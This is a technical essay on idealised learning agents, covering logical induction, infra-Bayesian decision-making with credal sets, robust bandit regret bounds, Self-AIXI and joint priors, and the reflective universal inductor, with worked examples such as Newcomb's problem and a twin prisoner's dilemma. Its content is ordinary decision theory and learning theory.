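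The theory also covers some decisions in which an agent that knows its own choice runs into a contradiction. Suppose that in every round the agent can take either $3 or a sealed box, which holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to leave it and is otherwise empty. If the agent knew that it would take the $3, it would know that the box held $10 and would want the box instead. If it knew that it would take the box, it would know that the box was empty and would want the $3. Oesterheld and colleagues trace such contradictions to the assumption of logical omniscience. Their agent tries the box from time to time, finds it empty, and settles on the $3 in almost every round. The box holds $10 whenever the agent leaves it, but the agent is right that it would gain nothing by taking the box, because the predictor would have expected that and the box would be empty.

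When several such agents play a game, what each one learns depends on what the others do while learning. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. Folk theorems in game theory show that many long-run outcomes are possible, including cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the theory limits the possible outcomes but does not determine which one occurs.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) interprets the central results on logical inductors and on these agents as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that nobody can reliably beat market prices because they already reflect the available information. A logical inductor prices statements, including statements about future observations, whereas the 2023 agent only estimates the reward it will get and doesn't need a probability for anything else it might see. The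 2023 agent's method also assumes that it can recover from testing a hypothesis, which is false if the hypothesis recommends walking off a cliff.

### Hypotheses that leave some observations open

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, started from a different problem. An agent's prior may contain no correct hypothesis about everything it observes, even when there is a simple and useful rule to learn. For example, the agent might receive an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for it to model. In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory for such cases.

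In this theory, "every even-numbered bit is 0" is a hypothesis even though it leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified. It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions over sequences under which the even-numbered bits are 0 with probability 1. In one member of the set, the odd bits are coin tosses; in another, they are all 1s; in a third, they encode the text of a novel. The set is convex, meaning any weighted average of its members is also a member. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces such sets to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who called them credal sets, and to Peter Walley, who built a general theory of imprecise probability around them.

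An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected value for an action, so it calculates the expected value under each distribution and takes the action whose lowest expected value is highest. This rule follows from a set of natural axioms about preferences, and ordinary expected utility follows from a slightly stronger set.

Suppose the agent may guess each bit or pass. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing earns nothing. Under the even-bit hypothesis, a guess of 0 in any even place is certain to be correct. In the odd places, any guess loses 1 in the worst case, so the agent passes. It earns 50 over the first 100 bits, whatever the odd bits are. A Bayesian agent that gave each odd bit a 70% chance of being 1 would guess 1 in those places and expect to earn another 20. If the odd bits were all 0, it would lose 50 there and finish with nothing.

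Such an agent can hold many incomplete hypotheses and give each a weight. The aim is that if any one of them is true, the agent eventually does about as well as it could have ensured by knowing that hypothesis from the start. The true process need not be in the prior, as long as it belongs to one of the sets, which is a considerably weaker requirement than a grain of truth. For example, "Carol never contradicts a correct answer" can be a hypothesis even though it doesn't specify which questions she will ask or what Bob is doing.

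### Updating a set

The obvious way to update a set is to condition each of its distributions separately on what the agent has observed. This can make an agent abandon its own plan. An urn like the one in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle about uncertain odds shows how. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If not, the agent learns this and bets on red or black, again for $1. With y yellow balls in the urn, the plans compare as follows:

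| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Chance of winning overall | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| bet on red | (30 + y)/90 | 1/3, if y = 0 |
| bet on black | (60 − y + y)/90 | 2/3, for every y |

The agent plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions every distribution on this. The worst case for red is still 1/3, which occurs if there are no yellow balls. The worst case for black is 0, because all 60 balls of unknown color may be yellow. The agent therefore switches to red, even though it had planned for this observation.

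For each distribution, infra-Bayesian updating also keeps the probability that the distribution gave to the observation and the value that the agent's plan would have earned if the observation had not occurred. With y yellow balls, the chance that the ball is not yellow is (90 − y)/90, and the winnings from yellow balls average y/90. When the agent includes both numbers, black is again worth 2/3 for every y, so the agent keeps to its plan. Like an updateless agent, it is still influenced by outcomes that it knows did not happen.

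The same bookkeeping makes observations of probability zero easier to handle. Suppose a 1 turns up in an even place, which every distribution in the even-bit set gave probability zero. The hypothesis then contributes only the value already earned elsewhere, which is the same for every action, so the choice depends only on the other hypotheses. The agent can compare actions without dividing by zero. If the even-bit rule was its only hypothesis, all its actions are now equally good, but unlike an agent with an inconsistent theory, it cannot derive that some absurd action is best.

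### Worlds that depend on the policy

A set of environments can also represent a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, which reacts to the agent's policy. An ordinary environment reacts to the agent's actions, so Kosoy and Appel use a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy. In each environment, the predictor has predicted the corresponding policy, and an agent that deviates from it enters an imaginary state of unlimited reward that they call Nirvana.

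| What the agent does | Predicted: closed box only | Predicted: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| takes both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Because the agent judges each policy by its worst case, environments in which the prediction is wrong don't affect its choice. It compares the results of each policy when the predictor has foreseen it, and takes only the closed box. The agent never expects to receive the Nirvana reward, whose purpose is to rule out the combinations that a perfect predictor makes impossible without requiring the agent to reason from a contradiction. However, the set must contain an environment for every policy. If the designer left out the one in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, taking both would seem to bring unlimited reward.

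The device has trouble with Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver predicts perfectly and the agent's policy is to pay in town. The hypothesis includes an environment in which the driver expects a refusal and leaves the agent in the desert. The agent never reaches town there, so it never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana. The worst case for paying is therefore 0, the same as for refusing, and the agent has no reason to pay.

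The problem disappears if the driver makes a mistake once in 10,000 times and takes an agent to town even though she expects it to refuse to pay. In the environment where she expects a refusal, an agent that would pay then has a small chance of reaching town, paying and entering Nirvana, where its reward is unlimited. Any chance of unlimited reward makes that environment better than the other one, so it is no longer the worst case. Paying is then worth $999,900 and refusing $100. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays this unreliable driver as long as she can make mistakes, however rarely, whereas the earlier agent that conditioned on being in town refused to pay her.

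### Learning with sets, 2024 to 2026

Much of the recent work on infra-Bayesian learning concerns bandits, the simplest problems in which an agent learns by acting. A bandit is a row of levers that each yield a reward when pulled. In the classical version, each lever's rewards follow a fixed probability distribution that the agent does not know. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaces each distribution with a credal set, from which an opponent may choose a different distribution on each pull. The agent does not know these sets and has to learn which lever has the best guaranteed average reward. Its regret is the difference between what that lever would have guaranteed and what the agent received.

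The paper proves upper bounds on regret for many natural families of sets, and lower bounds showing that the parameters in the upper bounds are in some sense necessary. In one special case, the upper bound after N rounds grows as D²√N, where D is the dimension of the problem, although earlier work had achieved D√N. With D = 10 and N = 10,000, and leaving out constants and logarithms, D²√N is 10,000, or one unit of regret per round, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1. D√N is 1,000, or a tenth of a unit per round.

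The 2024 paper left open whether the method extends from bandits to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the agent's situation, and when a program can carry it out efficiently. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the study of regret from bandits to a broader class of repeated decisions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies efficiency and compares robust bandits with smoothed online learning, in which an opponent must choose from distributions that are not too concentrated on a few outcomes. That restriction makes efficient learning possible if the learner has a routine that finds the best hypothesis for given data. But a learner facing a robust bandit has to discover which set of distributions its opponent is choosing from, while a learner in the smoothed setting knows this in advance.

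*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Agents that choose by the worst case should have an advantage there. A harder test is how much reward they get, compared with classical agents, when the environment is not adversarial.

### What each approach gives up

A logical inductor assigns one probability to every sentence, but these probabilities are not kept consistent from day to day, or even within a day. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps its plans consistent but has no single probability for many of its possible observations. For example, it can only assign the range from 0 to 1 to the chance that the next odd-numbered bit is 1.

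The two approaches also idealise the agent differently. Logical induction describes reasoners that have not yet worked out what follows from their beliefs. Basic infra-Bayesianism assumes the agent knows the consequences of each hypothesis and can find the worst distribution in a possibly enormous set. It can leave open what an intractable process will do, but it has no counterpart to the way a logical inductor raises its probability for a conjecture as evidence accumulates.

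Caution also has drawbacks. If 99% of the odd bits are 1s and no hypothesis in the agent's prior captures this, the agent will never start guessing the odd bits. A logical inductor would learn the frequency, since a trader could profit from it. And if a set of probabilities is broad enough to include a disaster after every action, all actions look equally bad. I think the even-bit agent's refusal to guess is sensible for a hundred bits but hard to defend after a million, so the approach depends heavily on having many narrower hypotheses.

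A logical inductor forecasts whether the light will be on, with a probability that stays close to 1/2. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumption about the light and decide only how to act. Suppose it must guess "on" or "off" and can randomize, guessing "on" with probability p. It is right with probability p if the light comes on and 1 − p if it stays off. The smaller of these is its worst case, which is largest at p = 1/2, so the agent chooses that value. A device that reads p and switches the light on only when p is below 1/2 will then leave the light off, and the agent will still be right half the time.

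## Predicting one's own actions together with one's observations, 2023 to 2026

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave part of what it will see unpredicted, while other recent agents predict even their own actions. After two attempts to step east, the robot in the four-cell corridor expected to see the goal with probability 0.22 if it tried east again and 0.68 if it tried west. To find its overall probability of seeing the goal, it also needs a probability for each action. If it expects to try east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, it should expect the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.68, or about 0.27.

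The robot can choose its next step without this number. But an agent that lacks the time to plan its whole future has to predict what it will do later. It also has to model itself if its neighbors are trying to predict it.

A joint prior covers actions and observations together. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every sequence in which they alternate. Meulemans and colleagues call such a hypothesis a universe, because it describes the agent as well as its surroundings. The agent conditions on its own actions just as it does on its observations:

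new weight of a universe = old weight × (probability of the action in that universe) / (agent's probability for the action)

Suppose two robots meet on a narrow road. Either both run program L, which keeps left with probability 0.9, or both run program R, which keeps right with probability 0.9, and each case has prior probability 1/2. At first, each robot assigns probability 1/2 to the other keeping left. After a robot keeps left, its probability for program L rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and its probability that the other keeps left rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The robot's action is evidence about the program they share, even though it has no effect on the other robot.

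A robot with one prior for itself and a separate one for its surroundings would have kept its probability at 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues call a prior coupled if the agent's policy is evidence about its environment. They prove that an agent with an uncoupled prior behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so any new behavior in a coupled agent must come from the coupling.

### Probabilities for one's own choices

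Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the options the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument for this view concerns bets. Suppose an agent prefers staying in to going for a walk, and values the difference at 10 cents. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it goes for a walk. An agent with the ticket would do better to walk, so it should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for it. That price doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought a walk was before the offer. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that bets are a poor way to measure such probabilities, because a bet changes what the agent will do, but that this doesn't show the probabilities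 are missing. Alan Hájek has also argued that it would be strange if a probability that the agent had a minute ago, and that onlookers still have, vanished when the agent began to deliberate.

Levi also argued that an agent has nothing left to decide if it is certain that it will choose rationally and knows which option is best. Such an agent must give every other option probability zero, and an option it is certain not to take is not really open to it. The natural reply is that the agent becomes certain only at the end of deliberation. Until then, it has not worked out which option is best and can give all of them positive probability. This reply fits an agent that needs time to think, but it fits an ideal agent less well, because an ideal agent already knows everything its beliefs imply.

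Recent formal agents avoid part of the dispute because they choose the action with the highest expected reward, without weighting any action's reward by their probability of taking it. Some also use probabilities for later actions, but the objection does not apply to these because the agent is not yet choosing among them. A coupled prior is harder to reconcile with Spohn's rule. In the robot example, the 0.82 came from how likely each program made the action the robot was considering. Spohn later developed a theory of games in which players' choices can depend on one another, and Meulemans and colleagues build on it.

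### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses each action by planning to the end of its life. In 2023 Elliot Catt and several co-authors, including Marcus Hutter, proposed a variant called Self-AIXI that replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It has AIXI's kind of prior over environments and a second, separate prior over policies. The average of these policies, ζ, predicts what the agent will do:

ζ(a | history) = Σ weight(π) × π(a | history)

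The agent updates the weights using its own past actions. At each step, it makes a single improvement on its predicted behavior by taking the action that would bring the most reward if it followed ζ from then on.

The improvements can accumulate. As the agent's record fills with improved actions, ζ learns to predict them. A single improvement on that prediction is then about as good as planning two steps ahead, and the next is about as good as planning three. Catt and his co-authors proved that under certain conditions Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's.

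One condition is that the prior over policies gives positive weight to the agent's own policy, a grain of truth about oneself. This is hard to satisfy because the agent's policy is defined as an improvement on ζ, so the class of policies must contain an improvement on its own average. Catt and his co-authors assumed that such a class existed but did not construct one.

Wyeth and colleagues showed that the class they had built with a reflective oracle contains the self-predicting agent. This holds because the class includes a suitable average of its own policies, and a program can query the oracle to find which action does best if the agent follows that average afterwards. The agent's beliefs about its own policy are therefore consistent. The policy is also limit-computable.

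#### A room the agent never enters

The other condition concerns actions that the agent does not take. An agent that behaved as ζ predicts might earn less than the best possible planner would. Roughly, this shortfall must not be much larger after any other action than after the actions the agent expects to take.

An agent that mispredicts its own later actions can keep choosing the worse option. For example, an agent might choose in every round between taking a coin worth 0.6 and entering a room with two levers, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. The agent knows which lever pays and would pull it if it entered the room, but ζ at first gives each lever probability 1/2 of being pulled. The agent therefore values entering the room at 0.5 and takes the coin. Because it never enters, ζ is never updated on which lever it would pull, and the agent keeps taking 0.6 when it could get 1.

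If the coin were worth 0.4, the agent would enter the room and pull the right lever. If it predicted its choice of lever by Laplace's rule, it would then assign probability 2/3 to pulling the right lever again, and a higher probability later.

Catt and his co-authors conjectured that the condition holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses, with perhaps a few exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. For Solomonoff's prior on a suitably chosen universal computer, they construct a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to the best policy. Agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead fail in the same way. Cole Wyeth had independently pointed to the failure in an Alignment Forum post, without a rigorous proof. An agent that plans further and further ahead as time passes does converge, but self-prediction then loses its main attraction, which was avoiding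 long planning.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also says that the 2023 proof relied on unjustified assumptions. It instead has the agent take a random action with a small probability ε at each step. In the example, the agent will eventually enter the room by accident and will probably pull the paying lever. Laplace's rule then makes entering worth about 0.67, more than the coin. The paper proves that with this change, Self-AIXI eventually comes close to the best possible reward, within a margin that depends on ε. Because the agent must keep taking random actions forever, it never quite reaches AIXI's performance.

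### AIXI with a joint prior

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but it treats its policy and its environment as unrelated. In the example of the two robots, it would learn that it usually keeps left but would not take this as evidence about the other robot. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that replaces the separate priors over policies and environments with a single prior. The hypotheses are programs that print actions and observations alternately, and each program gets Solomonoff's weight. The agent plans as well as possible given the resulting predictions.

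This agent's prior has no grain of truth about the agent itself. No ordinary program can perform the calculations the agent uses to choose its actions, so no hypothesis in the prior describes what it does. Ordinary AIXI has the same limitation, but it matters less because AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input and do not have to predict them. With a joint prior, a program that predicts every observation correctly can still lose weight because it mispredicts the agent's actions.

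As a result, Wyeth and Hutter prove, the agent fails to learn from certain adversarial, uncomputable sequences of actions and observations. Solomonoff's prior fails similarly on sequences in which every second symbol follows a rule and an adversary picks the rest. Here the agent's own actions can be the symbols that no hypothesis predicts. For an agent to be part of its world, then, its prior must cover its own actions and also include agents that reason as it does.

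### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues tried to supply such a prior with a framework they published in November 2025. They wanted a class of universes that contains every computable universe, every universe in which one or more agents using this same class act in a computable environment, and as little else as possible.

They meet these demands with the variant of the reflective oracle mentioned earlier. A program can query the oracle about whether a predictor, called the reflective universal inductor, gives a symbol b a probability above a fraction p after a history h. The oracle answers by the same rules as a reflective oracle. The predictor is the weighted average of all programs that may consult this oracle, so its predictions depend on the oracle's answers.

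Their existence proof covers every universal prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, but they do not know whether there is only one such oracle for each prior. They also show that reflective oracles can serve the same purpose, and each device has advantages:

| | Reflective oracle | Inductor's oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | any program that uses the oracle | the shared predictor only |
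| Probability lost when a program never halts | assigned to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | left out |
| Priors | may differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| Questions per symbol | unlimited | at most a number that the program works out beforehand |
| Planning | to the end of time | a limited number of steps, with approximate values |

The program in the earlier example prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never halts. The inductor counts only the 0.5 and the 0.3, as Solomonoff did. Meulemans and colleagues suggest interpreting the missing 0.2 as the probability that the universe ends, and the agent with it. This resembles the earlier reading of AIXI's missing probability as the chance of death.

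The self-defeating light gives the same result as Putnam's diagonal program with a reflective oracle. Suppose a device queries the new oracle each day on whether the inductor's probability for light is above 1/2, and switches the light on only if the oracle returns 0. The device is one of the universes in the inductor's average, so the inductor's forecast equals 1/2 on all but finitely many days.

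Because of the limit on questions, agents with the new oracle can only approximate the best plan. If they look further ahead over time and their errors shrink towards zero, programs with the oracle can carry out their policies. The class then includes universes that contain several of these agents, and each agent learns to predict both itself and the others.

### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

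The difference in behavior is clearest when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. But two copies that reason in the same way will make the same choice, so each gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

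Meulemans and colleagues let two such agents play each other repeatedly. The agents have the same prior and the same rule for breaking ties, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows at first that the other is a copy. Each assigns probability α to their having the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool.

Let c be an agent's current probability that its opponent is a copy of it. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1, but it raises the probability of the opponent's cooperation by c, because a copy would do the same. The opponent's cooperation adds 2 to the agent's reward, so the agent cooperates if 2c is greater than 1, that is, if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

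Suppose α is 0.1. In the pool, 5% of the policies by weight defect forever against a defector, and in each round half of the others that have defected so far cooperate for the first time. While both agents defect, a copy was certain to match the agent's moves, but an independent opponent might not have:

| Round | Chance that an independent opponent would have defected so far | Probability of a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
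|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0.109 | 0.504 | +0.01 |

Both agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate in the fifth. Their moves continue to match, so the probability of a copy never falls, and they cooperate forever. If α were 0.04, the probability of a copy would never rise above 0.45, and they would defect forever. The threshold for α in this example is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.048.

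Against an opponent that always defects, an agent with α = 0.1 would also cooperate in the fifth round. It would get 0 instead of 1, learn that its opponent is not a copy of itself, and defect from then on, so it would lose one unit in total by cooperating.

#### Evidence or effect

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, because the agent counts its own cooperation as evidence about its opponent. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice does not affect the opponent's move, so the agent gives up 1 unit and gets nothing in return. An agent can follow causal decision theory with the same joint prior if it updates on its observations but not on the action it is considering. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version because it allows similar agents to cooperate and uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which predictive models already estimate.

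The agent's expectation is correct for exact copies, since they always make the same move. Theorists disagree about whether this correlation gives an agent a reason to act when its act does not cause the correlation. An accurate prior cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept every probability in the table.

An ordinary Bayesian agent with separate priors can also end up cooperating if it does not know the rules of the game. It might give probability α to an environment that copies its move. It would then behave much like the embedded agent, but from the mistaken belief that its cooperation causes the opponent's. Meulemans and colleagues think a large α is easier to justify for the embedded agent, because a universe with two identical agents has a short description, whereas an environment that copies moves is an ad hoc assumption.

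#### Equilibria for similar agents

Mutual cooperation between the twins is not a Nash equilibrium, because that concept holds the other player's strategy fixed when one player deviates. Meulemans and colleagues define two other kinds of equilibrium without this assumption.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own joint beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In a repeated game with known payoffs, agents eventually get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and give every history a positive probability. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection between the twins are both equilibria of this kind.

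An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on what would happen if one of them deviated. Without this agreement, an agent can settle into a policy that is best only according to mistaken beliefs about deviations that never happen. The agents derive their shared predictions from a common distribution over how their policies may be related, such as through kinship or a common designer. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some such distribution, but some embedded equilibria are not Nash equilibria. If all the agents in a repeated game start with the same joint prior, their behavior approaches an embedded equilibrium.

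### Actions of probability zero

Once the twins have cooperated for a long time, each is nearly certain that it will cooperate again. If this probability reached 1, the agent could no longer condition on defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the prior to give every finite history a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. A designer can ensure this by adding one universe in which all actions and observations are random.

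This makes the division possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose the random universe is the only one in the prior in which the agent ever defects. Conditional on defecting, the agent becomes certain that everything is random, and it values defection on that basis. A broad prior reduces this problem. A random universe gives a history of 100 bits a probability of only 2^(−100), so universes that follow the usual laws except for this one action will soon outweigh it. But the agent's estimate then depends on which of these universes has the most weight.

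At the limit of complete certainty, Meulemans and colleagues approximate the agent's beliefs by a series in which defecting has a small positive probability that shrinks to zero. They take the limit of the conditional probabilities along the series. The result depends on the series:

| What happens in the rare cases | Opponent's move if the agent defects | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| both agents defect | defect | 1 |
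| only this agent defects | cooperate | 3 |

Cooperating is worth 2, so the agent should cooperate according to the first series and defect according to the second. Both series end in the same certainty that both agents will cooperate, and no observation made while they cooperate can favor one series over the other. The agent's action therefore depends on an ambiguity that affects only a calculation in Kolmogorov's treatment of events with probability zero. In embedded equilibria, the shared distribution resolves the ambiguity, but the agents need some way to obtain that distribution.

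### How much depends on the prior

Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior is coupled whichever universal computer the designer chooses, because similar agents have a short joint description. If an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, an unrelated opponent of the same complexity takes another 1,000, but a copy takes only the few bits needed to specify that it is a copy. A coupled prior gives a tighter bound on the agent's total loss where agents resemble one another and a looser bound where they do not. Averaged over the universes in the prior, the coupled predictor is never worse than an uncoupled one.

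The theorem does not imply that twins will cooperate. In the example above, α had to exceed roughly the weight of the policies that defect forever against a defector, and these are simple too. Suppose that on one universal computer, specifying a copy takes 5 bits and specifying permanent defection takes 10. Then α is about 1/32, the defecting policies weigh about 1/1,000, and the twins end up cooperating. On a computer where the two lengths are swapped, they defect forever. The theorem holds for both computers because it shows only that some pairs of policies and environments are very similar, not how α compares with the weight of defection.

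Ordinary AIXI already depends heavily on the choice of universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) measures a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any policy that is optimal under one universal prior, the paper constructs another prior under which that policy scores almost 0 while some other policy scores almost 1. The new prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment where the first policy's first action forfeits the reward. It puts the rest on the old prior, so it still covers every environment. Almost any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores very well under some universal prior.

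Observation may not correct such a prior, as Leike and colleagues showed with a dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove an extreme version of this problem for agents that do not know their rewards in advance. For any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which those policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium. It is enough for each agent to expect disaster if it deviates. Their convergence theorem for such agents therefore guarantees accurate forecasts of what the agents will see but barely restricts how they will behave. They propose adapting Thompson sampling to coupled beliefs in future work.

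Changing an embedded agent's prior also changes the universe it is trying to learn about, because that universe includes the agent, whose policy follows from its prior. An ordinary agent's true environment is the same whatever prior the designer chooses. To check that an embedded agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true universe positive probability, the designer must first work out what an agent with that prior would do.

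### Without an algorithm

The reflective universal inductor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it. A real agent could at best approximate it. The construction depends on the inductor learning programs that consult it, and an approximation may not learn the programs that consult that approximation.

Meulemans and colleagues compare their inductor to neural networks that learn to predict both actions and observations from records of interacting agents. Such a network avoids an infinite regress because it makes forecasts without simulating what each agent thinks the others think. When its forecasts are wrong, as they can be, Meulemans and colleagues suggest that reasoning explicitly through a few levels of mutual prediction may help. An ideal inductor would gain nothing from this, because the extra reasoning adds computation but no new observations.
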